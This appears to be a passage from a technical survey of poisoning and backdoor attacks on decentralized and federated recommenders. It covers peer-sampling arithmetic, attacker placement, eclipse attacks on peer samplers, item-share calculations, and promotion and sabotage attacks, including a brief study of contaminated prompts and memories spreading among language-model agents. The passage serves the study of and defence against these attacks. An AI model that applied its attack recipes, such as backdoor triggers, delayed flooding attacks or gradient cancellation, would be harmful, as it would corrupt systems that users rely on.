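The effective fraction exceeds the population share because it describes the worst draw. In one of El Mrini and colleagues' experiments, 10 of 100 nodes are malicious and each honest node draws 15 peers per round for 200 rounds. The average draw contains about 1.5 malicious peers. But the 90 honest nodes make 18,000 draws in total, and at least one of those is quite likely to contain 6 or 7. They set $\hat b$, the limit on malicious peers in a draw, at 7, which gives an effective fraction of 7/16, or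 0.44, counting the node itself. By the hypergeometric formula, all 18,000 draws stay within that limit about 97% of the time.

They choose these settings by simulation. For each candidate number of peers, a program generates one hypergeometric draw for every honest node in every round, records the largest number of malicious peers, and repeats the process a few times. The designer then picks the smallest number of peers that keeps the effective fraction below the level the defence can handle. The settings in their main experiments are:

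| Nodes | Malicious nodes | Peers drawn | Rounds | Limit on malicious peers | Effective adversarial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 15 | 200 | 7 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 6 (20%) | 15 | 200 | 6 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 3 (15%) | 6 | 2,000 | 3 | 0.43 |

The network with the largest population share has the lowest effective fraction. It contains only six malicious nodes, so a user who draws all of them still has nine honest peers. In the 20-node network, the chance of drawing all three malicious nodes is about 2%, so it happens hundreds of times over 2,000 rounds. If each user drew all 19 others, the effective fraction would fall to 3/20, the same as the population share. A designer therefore can't conclude much from a population share of 10% or 20% without also knowing the number of peers and the size of the network.

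One might expect large networks to need far more peers per user, since they make so many more draws. In fact the number grows only logarithmically. El Mrini and colleagues show that the chance of one draw reaching the limit is at most exp(−*sD*), where *D* measures how far the tolerated fraction of malicious peers lies above their actual share. This chance shrinks exponentially as *s* grows, while the number of draws is just the number of rounds *T* multiplied by the number of honest users *H*. To keep all of them within the limit with probability *p*, it is enough to have

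$$s \ge \frac{1}{D}\ln\!\left(\frac{T H}{1-p}\right), \qquad D=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

where α is the tolerated fraction among the drawn peers. With β at 10% and α near one half, *D* is about 0.51. Multiplying the number of honest users by ten then adds ln(10)/0.51 to the requirement, or between four and five peers. Going from 100 nodes to 100,000 should therefore add about 14.

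The simulations agree well with the hypergeometric formula. El Mrini and colleagues found that 30 peers were enough to keep an honest majority for every honest node over 200 rounds in a network of 100,000 with 10,000 malicious nodes. (They mention 80,000 honest nodes, but a 10% malicious share leaves 90,000.) The formula gives roughly a 6% chance that any of the 18 million draws would lack an honest majority. In a fixed network, each node would need 20,001 neighbours to guarantee an honest majority wherever the attackers were, because all 10,000 could be among its neighbours.

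The malicious share matters much more than the size of the network. If 20% of those 100,000 nodes were malicious, 30 peers would no longer be enough, because malicious peers would outnumber the honest models in more than 800 draws. Likewise, El Mrini and colleagues report that in the 100-node network with 15 peers, having more than 10 malicious nodes raises the effective fraction above one half.

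The mathematical guarantees are much more conservative than the simulations. For the 100,000-node example and a 95% chance of success, the inequality above requires roughly 40 peers rather than 30. A simpler formula in the same paper, which also keeps the effective fraction roughly proportional to the population share, requires 635. Belal and colleagues' bound is similarly loose. For a user with 20 peers, an expected malicious share of 10% and a 0.1% risk of failure, it gives 12 malicious peers, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives 7. Preparing for 12 can mean discarding 12 of the 20 models, and most of those discarded are usually honest.

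The effective fraction is also a strict standard, because one bad draw for one user counts as a failure even if that user recovers in the next round. A recommender might withstand many such draws, so an effective fraction above one half removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that recommendations will get worse.

### Why pulling limits attackers more than pushing

All these calculations assume that the receiving user chooses the peers. In this approach, called pulling, a device picks some peers at random and requests their models. A malicious node can send a harmful model when asked, but it can't make other users request its model more often.

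In a push system, the sender chooses who receives its model. In the original method of de Vos and colleagues, each node sends its model to *s* random others, but malicious nodes can ignore that limit. In a network of 6,040 users, 60 of them malicious, where each user is supposed to push to 50 others, an honest user receives about 50 honest updates per round. If every malicious user sends to everyone, each honest user also receives 60 poisoned updates. Malicious users then make up 1% of the network but send about 55% of the updates that each honest user receives in every round.

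Such a flood would at least be noticeable, because honest pushing spreads the load fairly evenly. When De Vos and colleagues simulated a network of 10,000 nodes, each sending to 13 others, nodes received fewer than 22 models in 99% of rounds. To balance the workload, they suggest that a node could process only a fixed number of models per round and ignore the rest, but this would be a weak defence against flooding. If the node accepts the earliest arrivals, attackers can send first. If it picks at random from everything it receives, the poisoned share stays at 55% on average.

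El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that pulling lets a malicious node hold up anyone who waits for its reply. They avoid the problem by assuming that all nodes work in step and that honest ones answer promptly, but people's phones are often switched off or out of range. If users stop waiting after a while, attackers can benefit from answering quickly instead. Someone who requests models from 2 malicious and 5 honest peers has a neighbourhood share of 29%, which rises to 40% if 2 of the honest peers fail to answer. Pulling also protects users only if the peers they can choose from are a fair sample of the network, and attackers can try to bias the service that supplies those peers.

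## Where malicious participants sit and how peers are chosen

Suppose 20 people train in a ring, each exchanging updates only with the person on either side, and 4 of them are malicious. The malicious share is 20% wherever the four sit, but their positions determine how many honest people receive poison directly. That number is two if the four sit next to each other and eight if they sit at every fifth place. The attacker can also concentrate the damage by putting them in every second place along one stretch, so that three honest people have only malicious neighbours and two more have one malicious neighbour each.

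Estimates based on random draws of peers average out these differences. The differences still matter when the network is fixed or when attackers can influence which peers are drawn.

### Attackers on the best-connected nodes

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of these attacks, using 100 or 150 simulated nodes that learn to read handwritten digits rather than make recommendations. Each malicious node stamps a small pattern on 20% of its training images and relabels them as zeros, but otherwise follows the protocol. The aim is to create a backdoor that makes honest models read any stamped digit as a zero while still reading clean digits correctly. Because this poisoning is targeted, it is closer to promoting a film than to sabotaging a recommender as a whole.

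Up to 30% of the nodes are malicious, and they sit either at random or on the nodes with the most links. With 45 malicious nodes out of 150, the effect of moving them depended heavily on the network. In a Zipf network, where most nodes have very few links and a handful have many, honest nodes' accuracy on clean digits was 38 percentage points lower on average with attackers on the hubs than with attackers at random. The backdoor worked on 48 points more of the stamped digits. In a small-world network, the differences were 6 points and 1 point. (The paper's conclusion swaps these last two figures.)

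The small-world result isn't surprising, since nodes in that network have about 20 links each and the best-connected ones have only a few more. Links are spread much less evenly in the Zipf network. If the number of links per node follows the law exactly, so that nodes with two links are a quarter as common as nodes with one and nodes with three are a ninth as common, the best-connected 30% of nodes have about three quarters of all link ends. If links otherwise join nodes at random, an honest node's typical neighbourhood share is then about 75%, although the population share is 30%.

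The 38-point loss is also a failure for the attacker, because the backdoor was not supposed to affect clean digits. PAMN had the same problem on MovieLens at a 5% malicious share. Good positions may therefore let an attacker succeed with fewer accounts, but they probably also lower the malicious share at which general quality starts to fall.

At the other end of the range, Pham and colleagues found that 5 malicious nodes out of 150 (3.3%) had almost no effect, even when placed on the hubs. They used a Zipf network where nodes were often offline and each message carried an eighth of the model. In the same setting, 40 attackers placed at random were only about 5% more harmful than 20 on the hubs, so targeting the hubs did almost as much harm as doubling the number of attackers. These results don't show that 3% is a safe share for recommenders, because these attackers only mislabelled their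 data, whereas attackers using PAMN write their gradients directly and needed a share of just 1%.

### Smaller messages and absent nodes

Sending an eighth of the model at a time saves bandwidth, but it also changed the attack. When nodes sent whole models, and sometimes when they sent quarters, honest nodes classified clean digits less accurately and the backdoor worked more often. With smaller parts, clean accuracy stayed close to normal and the backdoor worked on only 10% to 20% of stamped digits, though this was still 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack. These figures are for 30% malicious nodes placed at random in networks with fairly even links. In the Zipf network, smaller parts sometimes increased the damage.

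Pham and colleagues suggest that splitting the model scatters the parameters that respond to the stamp, so honest nodes are less likely to pick them up. A recommender might benefit less, because one film's embedding may be only 32 numbers, which could all be sent in the same part.

They also tested intermittent presence by giving each node a 20% chance of being online in any round. Honest nodes learned more slowly, but the attack ended up about as strong as before, except when nodes sent whole models. In that case, honest nodes recovered better because the attackers were usually offline too.

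A real attacker has little reason to go offline. If 5 malicious nodes were always on and the 145 honest ones were on 20% of the time, the attackers would make up about 15% of the nodes online at a typical moment, not 3.3%. With 45 attackers, they would make up 68% instead of 30%. Pham and colleagues planned to study attackers who never disconnect, but the paper doesn't include that test. Existing defences may not work well under these conditions. Gregoriadis and colleagues note that defences for decentralized learning assume synchronized rounds, and they describe robustness under irregular, asynchronous gossip as an open problem.

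### Positions that spread poison furthest

Counting links is a crude way to choose positions, since two hubs may reach the same people. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, published in September, score a whole set of malicious nodes together. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may break the protocol in any way.) The score is

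$$\Phi_T(W,B)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik}$$

Here *H* is the set of honest nodes, *B* is the set of malicious nodes and *T* is the number of rounds. The matrix *W* holds the weight each node gives to every other node's model when averaging. Its power $W^t$ gives the weight that something sent by node *k* has when it reaches node *i* after *t* rounds, including through honest intermediaries. The score is therefore the total malicious influence that an average honest node receives during training.

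In a network of one central node linked to three outside nodes, the averaging rule in the study gives every link a weight of 1/4. If the central node is malicious, each honest node gives it a weight of 1/4 in the first round. If an outside node is malicious, the central node gives it 1/4 and the other two give it nothing, for an average of 1/12. The central attacker is therefore three times as influential in the first round, and 2.4 times as influential over two rounds (0.5 against 0.21). The ratio keeps falling towards 1 because repeated averaging eventually spreads every node's influence evenly. Under this rule, position mostly affects how quickly an attacker's influence spreads. Position would matter more if nodes gave equal weight to all the models they hold, since each outside node would then give the central node a weight of one half.

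The attacker finds good positions by repeatedly adding the node that raises the score most, then swapping nodes until no swap raises it further. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested this on digit classification with 5 malicious nodes out of 50, in networks where nodes averaged four to five links. The table shows four of their six network types after 30 rounds. The accuracy loss comes from an untargeted attack that adds a large fixed error to every model the malicious nodes send.

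| Network | Accuracy lost, in points: random / most links / optimized | Backdoor success: random / most links / optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few hubs) | 14.1 / 19.6 / 20.5 | 19.7% / 49.6% / 59.5% |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 / 19.3 / 20.8 | 17.0% / 50.4% / 60.6% |
| Ring of small, tight groups | 18.2 / 18.4 / 21.2 | 38.6% / 37.0% / 44.0% |
| Links between nearby nodes | 15.2 / 15.3 / 20.6 | 32.3% / 29.3% / 48.9% |

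With attackers fixed at 10% of participants, the backdoor's success in the core-and-periphery network ranged from 17% to 61% depending on where they sat. Position mattered much less for the untargeted attack, probably because its error is large enough to survive many rounds of averaging, while a backdoor fades after a few steps. If item promotion fades in the same way, position should matter more for promotion than for sabotage, though nobody seems to have tested this in a recommender.

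Placing attackers at the best-connected nodes worked well only in networks with real hubs. In the last two networks, it did no better than random placement. An older method from *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), which keeps attackers far apart, showed roughly the opposite pattern. The differences between optimized and best-connected placement are less certain than those between optimized and random placement, because each figure averages only five runs and the backdoor results varied a lot.

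The position of malicious nodes can also distort tests of defences. Gabrielli and Tolomei retested BALANCE, a published defence in which a node accepts only models close to its own, on the networks from its original evaluation, with 4 malicious nodes out of 20. Moving those four nodes raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% in a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% in a ring. A claim that a defence tolerates 20% malicious nodes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where those nodes were placed.

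This finding partly conflicts with theory. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) derives error bounds for training in which malicious participants mislabel their data. The errors depend on the shape of the network for robust aggregation, but not for a plain weighted mean. The two results may be compatible. Thirty rounds may be too few for averaging to even out the attackers' influence, and in a 300-round test with BALANCE, where honest nodes do filter what they receive, the extra damage from well-placed attackers kept growing.

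Gabrielli and Tolomei assume a fixed network and an attacker who knows its full layout. In *DBA-DFL*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers don't know the full layout and can't choose their positions. Ten attackers among 40 image-classifying nodes each planted one piece of a shared backdoor trigger. The attack became much weaker when the attackers were unevenly spread, because some honest nodes were too far from some of the pieces.

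To fix this, the attackers worked out how far apart they were. Each one trained its model to mislabel a distinctive image, and the others tracked how strongly the same mistake appeared in their own models over time. The attackers then formed groups of near neighbours, and each group divided the complete trigger among its members. This worked better than both the scattered version and a version in which every attacker used the whole trigger. Attackers in poor positions can therefore recover some of the lost effect without outside knowledge of the network.

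In a recommender that matches people by taste, a malicious account can also gain different neighbours by changing its item table, an option neither study considers. With a sufficiently typical profile, it could become a hub by itself.

### How attackers crowd a peer list

When nodes keep drawing new peers, an attacker cannot hold a permanent position, so it tries to appear in as many address lists as possible. Nodes typically refresh these lists by asking peers for theirs. Malicious peers can choose to send only each other's addresses, rather than the mix of honest and malicious addresses that an honest peer would send.

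Suppose a fraction *x* of the addresses on honest nodes' lists are malicious, and each node replaces its list with addresses it gets by asking random peers from that list. An address it receives is honest only if both the peer and the address on that peer's list are honest, which has probability (1 − *x*)², so each round squares the honest fraction. If 20% of addresses start out malicious, the malicious fraction grows to 36%, 59%, 83% and 97% in four rounds. Starting from 1%, it passes 50% in the seventh round. Without a defence, the share of malicious participants determines only how long the takeover takes.

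Real samplers have defences. BRAHMS, a 2008 design that much later work builds on, limits how often nodes can announce themselves and fills part of each list from a history sample. Each slot in that sample applies its own scrambling function to every address it receives and keeps the address with the lowest result. Repeating an address doesn't help an attacker, because it gives the same result each time.

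The rest of the list is still vulnerable. In *AUPE*, Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère (2026) simulated 10,000 nodes, each with a list of 160 addresses. When 26% of nodes were malicious, their addresses ended up filling 77% of the lists under BRAHMS. AUPE, a design first presented in 2024, counts how often each address has appeared and admits it with a probability equal to the lowest count divided by that address's count. If the rarest address has appeared 4 times, one that has appeared 40 times gets in 10% of the time. This reduced the malicious share to 46%.

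The full version adds trusted nodes, which run on secure hardware and pool their counts. Mukam and colleagues report that when 26% of nodes are malicious, the malicious share of the lists then converges to 26%. This probably overstates the improvement slightly, because going from 77% to 26% would be a cut of two thirds, and the largest cut they report at any share is 60%, which would leave about 31%. The advantage over BRAHMS also disappears by the time 40% of nodes are malicious.

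In a second paper, *Hopper*, the same three researchers describe a way round their own defence, AUPE (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere, 2026). Malicious nodes behave normally for 10,000 rounds, then start to advertise only each other. By then, an honest node in this smaller simulation has seen each of the 1,000 addresses about 200 times. If malicious addresses then appear ten times as often as honest ones, by the time each honest address has appeared 5 more times, for a total of 205, each malicious one has appeared 50 more times, for a total of 250. AUPE would therefore still admit a malicious address 82% as readily as an honest one (205/250), whereas counting only recent appearances would reduce this to 10% (5/50).

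Hopper-D is the version that handles this best, though its results are still far from perfect. It halves its counts whenever its small memory fills up, so old behaviour gradually stops mattering.

| Sampler | Nodes | Population share | Malicious part of honest nodes' lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAHMS | 10,000 | 26% | 77% |
| AUPE without trusted nodes | 10,000 | 26% | 46% |
| AUPE, start of a delayed attack | 1,000 | 20% | About 68% |
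| Hopper-D after a delayed attack | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Hopper-D after a delayed attack | 1,000 | 20% | About 26% |
| Hopper-D after a delayed attack | 1,000 | 30% | About 47% |
| Hopper-D after a delayed attack | 1,000 | 40% | About 70% |

The two simulations aren't directly comparable, because the second uses fewer nodes and lists of only 20 addresses. But the delayed attack is a serious problem for AUPE's convergence claim. When 20% of participants were malicious, they were still overrepresented in AUPE's lists 10,000 rounds later, which would be about a week at one round a minute.

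If 20% of participants are malicious and a user draws 7 peers, the chance of a malicious majority is 3% under fair sampling. It rises to 8% if the user's list is 26% malicious, and to 85% if the list is 68% malicious. These probabilities are based only on the makeup of the lists. Mukam and colleagues leave testing whether cleaner lists improve training to future work. Both papers assume that something else stops the attacker from registering fake identities.

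Some samplers create hubs to spread information faster. Elevator, for example, gives every node the same few hubs by favouring addresses that already appear on many lists. Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, simulated attacks on it with 1,000 nodes and 10 hubs. When 1% of nodes were malicious and advertised each other, they took 13.4% of the hub places on average. Their control rose sharply at around 2%, and at 5% they held all ten. Attackers who each advertised only themselves held just 9.5% of the places at a 5% share, less than the coordinated attackers held at 1%.

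The jump comes at about 20 malicious nodes, which is also the length of each address list. Legheraba and colleagues suspect that the two numbers are linked, since 20 attackers can fill a whole list with each other's addresses. If so, the jump depends on the number of attackers rather than their share, and 20 might be enough even in a much larger network, where they would make up far less than 2% of the nodes. The simulations don't vary the size of the network or the lists, so they can't confirm this.

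LIFT, the proposed remedy, waits for hubs to form and then has all honest nodes replace them with the same pseudo-random selection. When 5% of participants were malicious, attackers held about 0.3 hubs on average after the replacement. At 10%, they regained 41% of the remaining hubs, and at 15%, about 63%. In a system whose hubs combine everyone's models, such a majority would give attackers much of the power of a malicious server.

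### Connectivity among language-model agents

In their August 2026 study of language-model agents, Hu and colleagues gave each user and item its own agent and varied how densely the agents were connected. They compromised 25% of user agents and 25% of item agents in the main experiments, and tried combinations of 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% in a follow-up. The attacks contaminate prompts and memories, not the trained weights, so these fractions aren't comparable with shares of poisoned updates.

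More attackers made contamination spread faster, level off sooner and end higher. The attackers' share affected user agents more than item agents. More connections had no uniform effect. In an attack that spreads a planted idea, letting each user agent consider more films per turn raised the final contamination of the film agents but had no consistent effect on that of the user agents.

A rough formula in the paper helps to explain why. It predicts the odds that a user agent is contaminated from the fraction of compromised item agents, α, and the number of items *k* that the user meets per turn:

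$$R_U=\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^k}{(1-\alpha)\,k\,\gamma+r}$$

The numerator is the chance of meeting at least one compromised item agent. The denominator is recovery, partly through clean contacts (γ) and partly independent of them (*r*). With α at 25%, going from one item per turn to three raises the numerator from 0.25 to 0.58 but also triples the number of clean contacts. The predicted odds fall by 23% if agents recover only through clean contacts, but more than double if contacts don't help them recover. Hu and colleagues found that the formula fitted some attacks and agent types much better than others, and they consider it too simple.

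The experiments involve 100 users and don't measure recommendation quality. They also vary how many users share each film, by giving the same users a catalogue of 200, 100 or 50 films. In the planted-idea attack, film agents in smaller catalogues met more users per turn and became contaminated faster and to a greater extent.

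## Why unpopular items need fewer attackers

When a device receives poisoned updates for a film, only honest updates for the same film can counteract them. Few honest users send updates for an unpopular film, because each honest user's device updates only the films in its own training sample. A malicious user can send an update for any film every time. The malicious share of updates for an unpopular film can therefore be far higher than the malicious share of users.

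### Deriving the item share

Let β be the population share and *r* the chance that an honest user updates the target item. Among *N* participants, βN are malicious and all of them update the target. Of the (1 − β)*N* honest users, only a fraction *r* do. The item share is therefore

$$\text{item share}=\frac{\beta N}{\beta N+(1-\beta)N\,r}=\frac{\beta}{\beta+(1-\beta)\,r}$$

The number of participants cancels out, so the formula also gives the expected share when a server samples a random batch of users each round. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the formula for that setting in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*.

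Suppose 10 of 1,000 participants are malicious. If each honest user has a 2% chance of updating an obscure film, the 990 honest users send about 20 updates for it, and the 10 poisoned updates make up about 34% of the total. If the chance is 50%, as for a popular film, the honest users send about 495 updates and the poisoned ones make up only about 2%.

| Chance that an honest user updates the item | Item share at β = 0.1% | At β = 1% | At β = 5% | β at which half the updates are poisoned |
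|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8% | 34% | 72% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 34% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 50% |

The last column, *r*/(1 + *r*), matters for defences that follow the majority of updates to each item, such as taking the median. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the median can't work in recommenders because, with half of all users malicious, honest updates would be in the majority only if more than 100% of honest users updated the item. This rules out the median's usual 50% guarantee, but whether the median fails when 5% of users are malicious depends on *r*.

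### Contrast samples can matter more than popularity

A model trained only on films people had chosen could learn to give everything a high score. Negative sampling prevents this by adding some unchosen films to each user's training sample and training the model to score them low. Even a film nobody has watched therefore receives some updates from honest users, which push its score down.

Suppose a fraction *a* of honest users have chosen the item, each user has chosen *n* of the *m* items, and the device samples *q* unchosen items for every chosen one. Then

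$$r=a+(1-a)\,\frac{qn}{m-n}$$

The table applies this to an item that no honest user has chosen, assuming that 1% of users are malicious and using each dataset's average history length. The true values of *r* are slightly higher because users with long histories sample disproportionately many items.

| Dataset | Average history | Items | *r* with one contrast item per choice | Item share | *r* with four | Item share |
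|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 106 | 1,682 | 6.7% | 13% | 27% | 3.6% |
| MovieLens-1M | 166 | 3,706 | 4.7% | 18% | 19% | 5.1% |
| Steam (games) | 31 | 5,134 | 0.6% | 63% | 2.4% | 30% |
| Amazon Digital Music | 10 | 11,797 | 0.09% | 92% | 0.35% | 74% |

The vulnerability of unpopular items therefore varies between datasets. The least popular film on MovieLens gets many more ratings from honest users than the least popular album on Amazon, because MovieLens users each rate many films and the catalogue is smaller.

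A designer could protect unpopular items by sampling more contrast items, but sampling too many worsens recommendations. On MovieLens-100K, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that recommendation quality peaked at intermediate values of *q*, the number of contrast items per choice, and was worse with 11 or more than with one.

In some systems, devices also send updates for unchosen items to hide what their owners chose. Mi and colleagues describe these "pseudo-interactions", which also raise *r*. Sending too many reduces recommendation quality and clogs the network, while sending too few reveals people's tastes.

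### Do zero updates count?

Of the 1,000 participants in the earlier example, about 970 send nothing or zeros for the obscure film. Suppose each of the 10 malicious users sends a push of +1 and each of the 20 honest ones sends −0.1. The pushes add up to 8, which moves the film up by 0.27 when averaged over the 30 non-zero updates, but by 0.008 when averaged over all 1,000 participants.

Counting the zeros makes the step 33 times smaller, but the poisoned updates still outweigh the honest ones five to one because both shrink by the same factor. The model learns about the film more slowly, and an attacker who can send larger gradients can offset this.

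That slow learning also harms honest training. *Federated Submodel Optimization for Hot and Cold Data Features* (2021) corrects it by multiplying each parameter's average by *N*/*n*, where *N* is the number of users and *n* is the number whose training involves that parameter. This gives the average over only the users involved. If the malicious accounts count as involved, the correction would enlarge their poison by the same factor of 33.

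The median, by contrast, is exactly zero when 970 of 1,000 values are zero, so the poison has no effect, but neither does any honest update. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, warn about this pull towards zero. They address it with sparse aggregation, which combines the updates to each item separately and leaves out users who have none. A median can then update unpopular items, but a small group of attackers can also become the majority of users sending updates for one of them.

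### Promotion with 5% of users malicious

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested attacks that promote a target item in federated recommenders. Their attack, PIECK, first identifies popular items by measuring how much each item's embedding changes between rounds, since the embeddings of popular items keep changing for longer. One version, PIECKIPE, then moves the target's embedding towards those of popular items. The other, PIECKUEA, uses popular items' embeddings as substitutes for user embeddings, which attackers can't see, and raises the target's score computed with them.

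The results below are for a model that scores items by multiplying and adding, with 5% of users malicious and one contrast item per choice. The item shares are calculated for a target that no honest user has chosen. HR@10 is the fraction of users whose one hidden item appears in their top ten.

| Dataset | Item share | ER@10, PIECKIPE | ER@10, PIECKUEA | HR@10, no attack | HR@10, PIECKUEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
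| MovieLens-100K | 44% | 87.5% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 57.7% |
| MovieLens-1M | 53% | 90.5% | 98.0% | 61.3% | 61.0% |
| Amazon Digital Music | 98% | 50.2% | 72.1% | 24.3% | 24.1% |

Both versions promoted the target widely and hardly changed ordinary recommendation quality. But exposure was lowest on Amazon, where the attackers would have almost no honest updates to compete with. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this to Amazon's larger catalogue. Attackers who control an item's updates still can't guarantee it a place in the top ten, because the item has to outscore nearly 12,000 others.

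Another of their tests separates the two effects better. On MovieLens-100K, they raised the number of contrast items from one to ten per choice, which should cut the item share from about 44% to 7%. PIECKIPE's exposure fell from 87.5% to 30.8%, but PIECKUEA's fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%. A good attack can evidently succeed with a small minority of an item's updates, at least when the server just adds them up. The item share measures what proportion of an item's updates are poisoned, but not how strong or well aimed those updates are.

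Attackers also don't have to divide their accounts between targets, because one account can update several items at once. When malicious users, who made up 5% of all users, trained one poisoned update and copied it to the five items they were promoting, the PIECKUEA attack reached an average exposure of 97.7%.

When a neural network replaced the simple multiplication, both versions reached 100% exposure on all three datasets, which suggests that popularity is not the only factor. The server also shares the network's weights, and every user trains them, so the malicious share of updates to those weights equals the malicious share of the population.

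### Sabotage with a single account

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues study an untargeted attack they call Spattack. *Spattack*, a paper by Yan, Hao and colleagues on promoting items to particular groups of users, uses the same name for a different attack.

Their first result does not require a majority of malicious users. A malicious user can send the negative of the sum of a film's honest gradients, which makes the average zero. Doing this for every film prevents any updates to the item table. Under plain averaging, one account is enough regardless of a film's popularity, provided the attacker knows all the honest gradients and can send a gradient of any size. Popularity only determines how large the poisoned gradient must be. Cancelling 500 similar gradients takes one 500 times the usual size, whereas cancelling 20 takes one only 20 times the usual size, which might attract less notice.

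Robust aggregation removes this shortcut, and then the number of honest updates matters. Suppose a rule can tolerate a malicious fraction up to α, a film receives *d* honest updates, and *b* malicious accounts all poison it. The rule loses its guarantee for that film when

$$\frac{b}{d+b}>\alpha,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d<\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,b$$

For the median, α is one half, so any film with fewer honest updates than there are attackers is vulnerable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues extend this to a whole catalogue by assuming that the fraction of items with *x* interactions is $Cx^{-\lambda}$, a power law with many unpopular items and a few very popular ones. The fraction of items the attacker can break is then at least

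$$1-\frac{C}{\lambda-1}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,b\right)^{1-\lambda}$$

On Steam, 197 malicious accounts would make up 5% of users, and 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions. The attackers could therefore outnumber the people who play almost any given game.

This calculation counts interactions and leaves out contrast samples. At one per interaction, contrast samples would add about 22 honest updates per game on Steam, which changes little. On MovieLens-1M they would add about 280 per film, more than the 186 malicious accounts at a 3% share, so no film would have a malicious majority. Yet at that share, the strongest version of the attack cut the median-protected system's HR@10 by 82%. Either the system's aggregation leaves out most contrast updates, or the attack doesn't need a majority to do serious damage.

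The tests at very low shares use MovieLens-100K, which has 943 honest users. HR@10 here is the fraction of honest users whose hidden film ranks in the top ten against 100 random films they haven't chosen, so guessing would score about 0.099. "All items" means that each malicious account poisons the whole catalogue. "Limited" means that it poisons no more items than the busiest honest user updates.

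| Malicious accounts | Averaging, all items | Averaging, limited | Median, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.385 |
| 1 (0.1%) | 0.100 | 0.247 | 0.382 |
| 5 (0.5%) | 0.103 | 0.175 | 0.374 |
| 9 (1%) | 0.099 | 0.142 | 0.351 |
| 29 (3%) | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.273 |
| 49 (5%) | 0.094 | 0.104 | 0.073 |

With plain averaging, a single malicious account made the recommender no better than guessing, so adding more made almost no difference. When each account could poison only a limited number of items, one account still cut the hit ratio by 39%, and the damage grew with the number of accounts. The median, which slightly lowers quality even without an attack, held up well when 1% of accounts were malicious but failed between 3% and 5%.

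These figures are for an attacker who sees every honest gradient. A weaker version of the attack doesn't need that knowledge, because every malicious account sends the same random noise. With 3% of users malicious and plain averaging, it cut HR@10 by 60% on MovieLens-100K, 58% on MovieLens-1M and 95% on Steam, where the resulting score of 0.032 was well below that of random guessing.

### Promotion to a chosen group with 0.1%

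Yan, Hao and colleagues studied an attacker who wants to reach only some users, such as a seller of health supplements looking for older people. The attacker picks a few items that these users tend to choose, then targets everyone who has interacted with all of those items.

Each malicious account creates two sets of fake user embeddings, one resembling the target group and one resembling all other users, and pushes the two sets apart. It then sends updates that raise the promoted item's score for the first set and lower it for the second. Malicious accounts made up 0.1% of participants on MovieLens-1M (six accounts) and 0.2% on the smaller datasets (about two accounts on MovieLens-100K and seven or eight on Steam).

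| Dataset | Population share | ER@10, target group | ER@5, others | ER@10, others | HR@10, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% | 8.48%, 8.17% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 7.83%, 7.85% |
| Steam | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% | 7.97%, 7.86% |

The attack put its items in every target user's top five and top ten. The target groups were small, though, with only seven users on MovieLens-100K and about 61 on Steam, a figure implied by the percentages reported for rival attacks. The attack was much better at keeping its items out of other users' top five than out of their top ten.

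Ordinary recommendation quality barely changed. The changes in hit ratio correspond to three fewer successful recommendations on MovieLens-100K, four fewer on Steam and one more on MovieLens-1M. The hit ratios are much lower than those in the other two studies, probably because the hidden item has to compete with the full catalogue, and they can't be compared with the losses in the sabotage tests.

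Sparse updates alone can't explain these results. With one contrast item per choice, the item share for an otherwise unchosen film would be about 2% on MovieLens-1M and 3% on MovieLens-100K. The attack also poisons the weights of the shared neural network, which helps it influence scores without dominating the film's updates. The item share does fit the median's results. The median reduced the target group's exposure to zero on both MovieLens datasets but left it at 100% in the top ten on Steam, where the item share would be about 25%. *Spattack* reports that even on MovieLens, the median stopped working once about 1% of users were malicious.

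### From a server to peers

The counting argument also applies to peers who exchange gradients. For Ana's device, the share of malicious peers in her neighbourhood replaces β in the formula. If 1 of her 50 peers is malicious and each honest peer has a 2% chance of updating film D, her device should receive about one honest update for the film alongside the poisoned one.

With numbers this small, item shares vary widely around the average. There is a 37% chance that none of the 49 honest peers updates the film, which gives an item share of 100%, and another 37% chance that exactly one does, which gives 50%. In a random draw at a 1% population share, about 60% of users have no malicious peer, so their item share is zero. A server would combine the same updates, giving everyone an item share of 34%.

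Matching people by taste also changes *r*. Ana's neighbours probably update the kinds of films she likes more often than average users do, so those films are better protected on her device. A film outside her group's tastes may receive only contrast updates.

Gossip learning needs a different calculation because nodes exchange whole models. Every peer sends an embedding for film D, even if it has never trained on the film. The poisoned fraction of these copies therefore equals the neighbourhood share, which is much lower than the item share would be. But most of the honest copies contain little information about the film, so averaging them dilutes the poison without correcting it.

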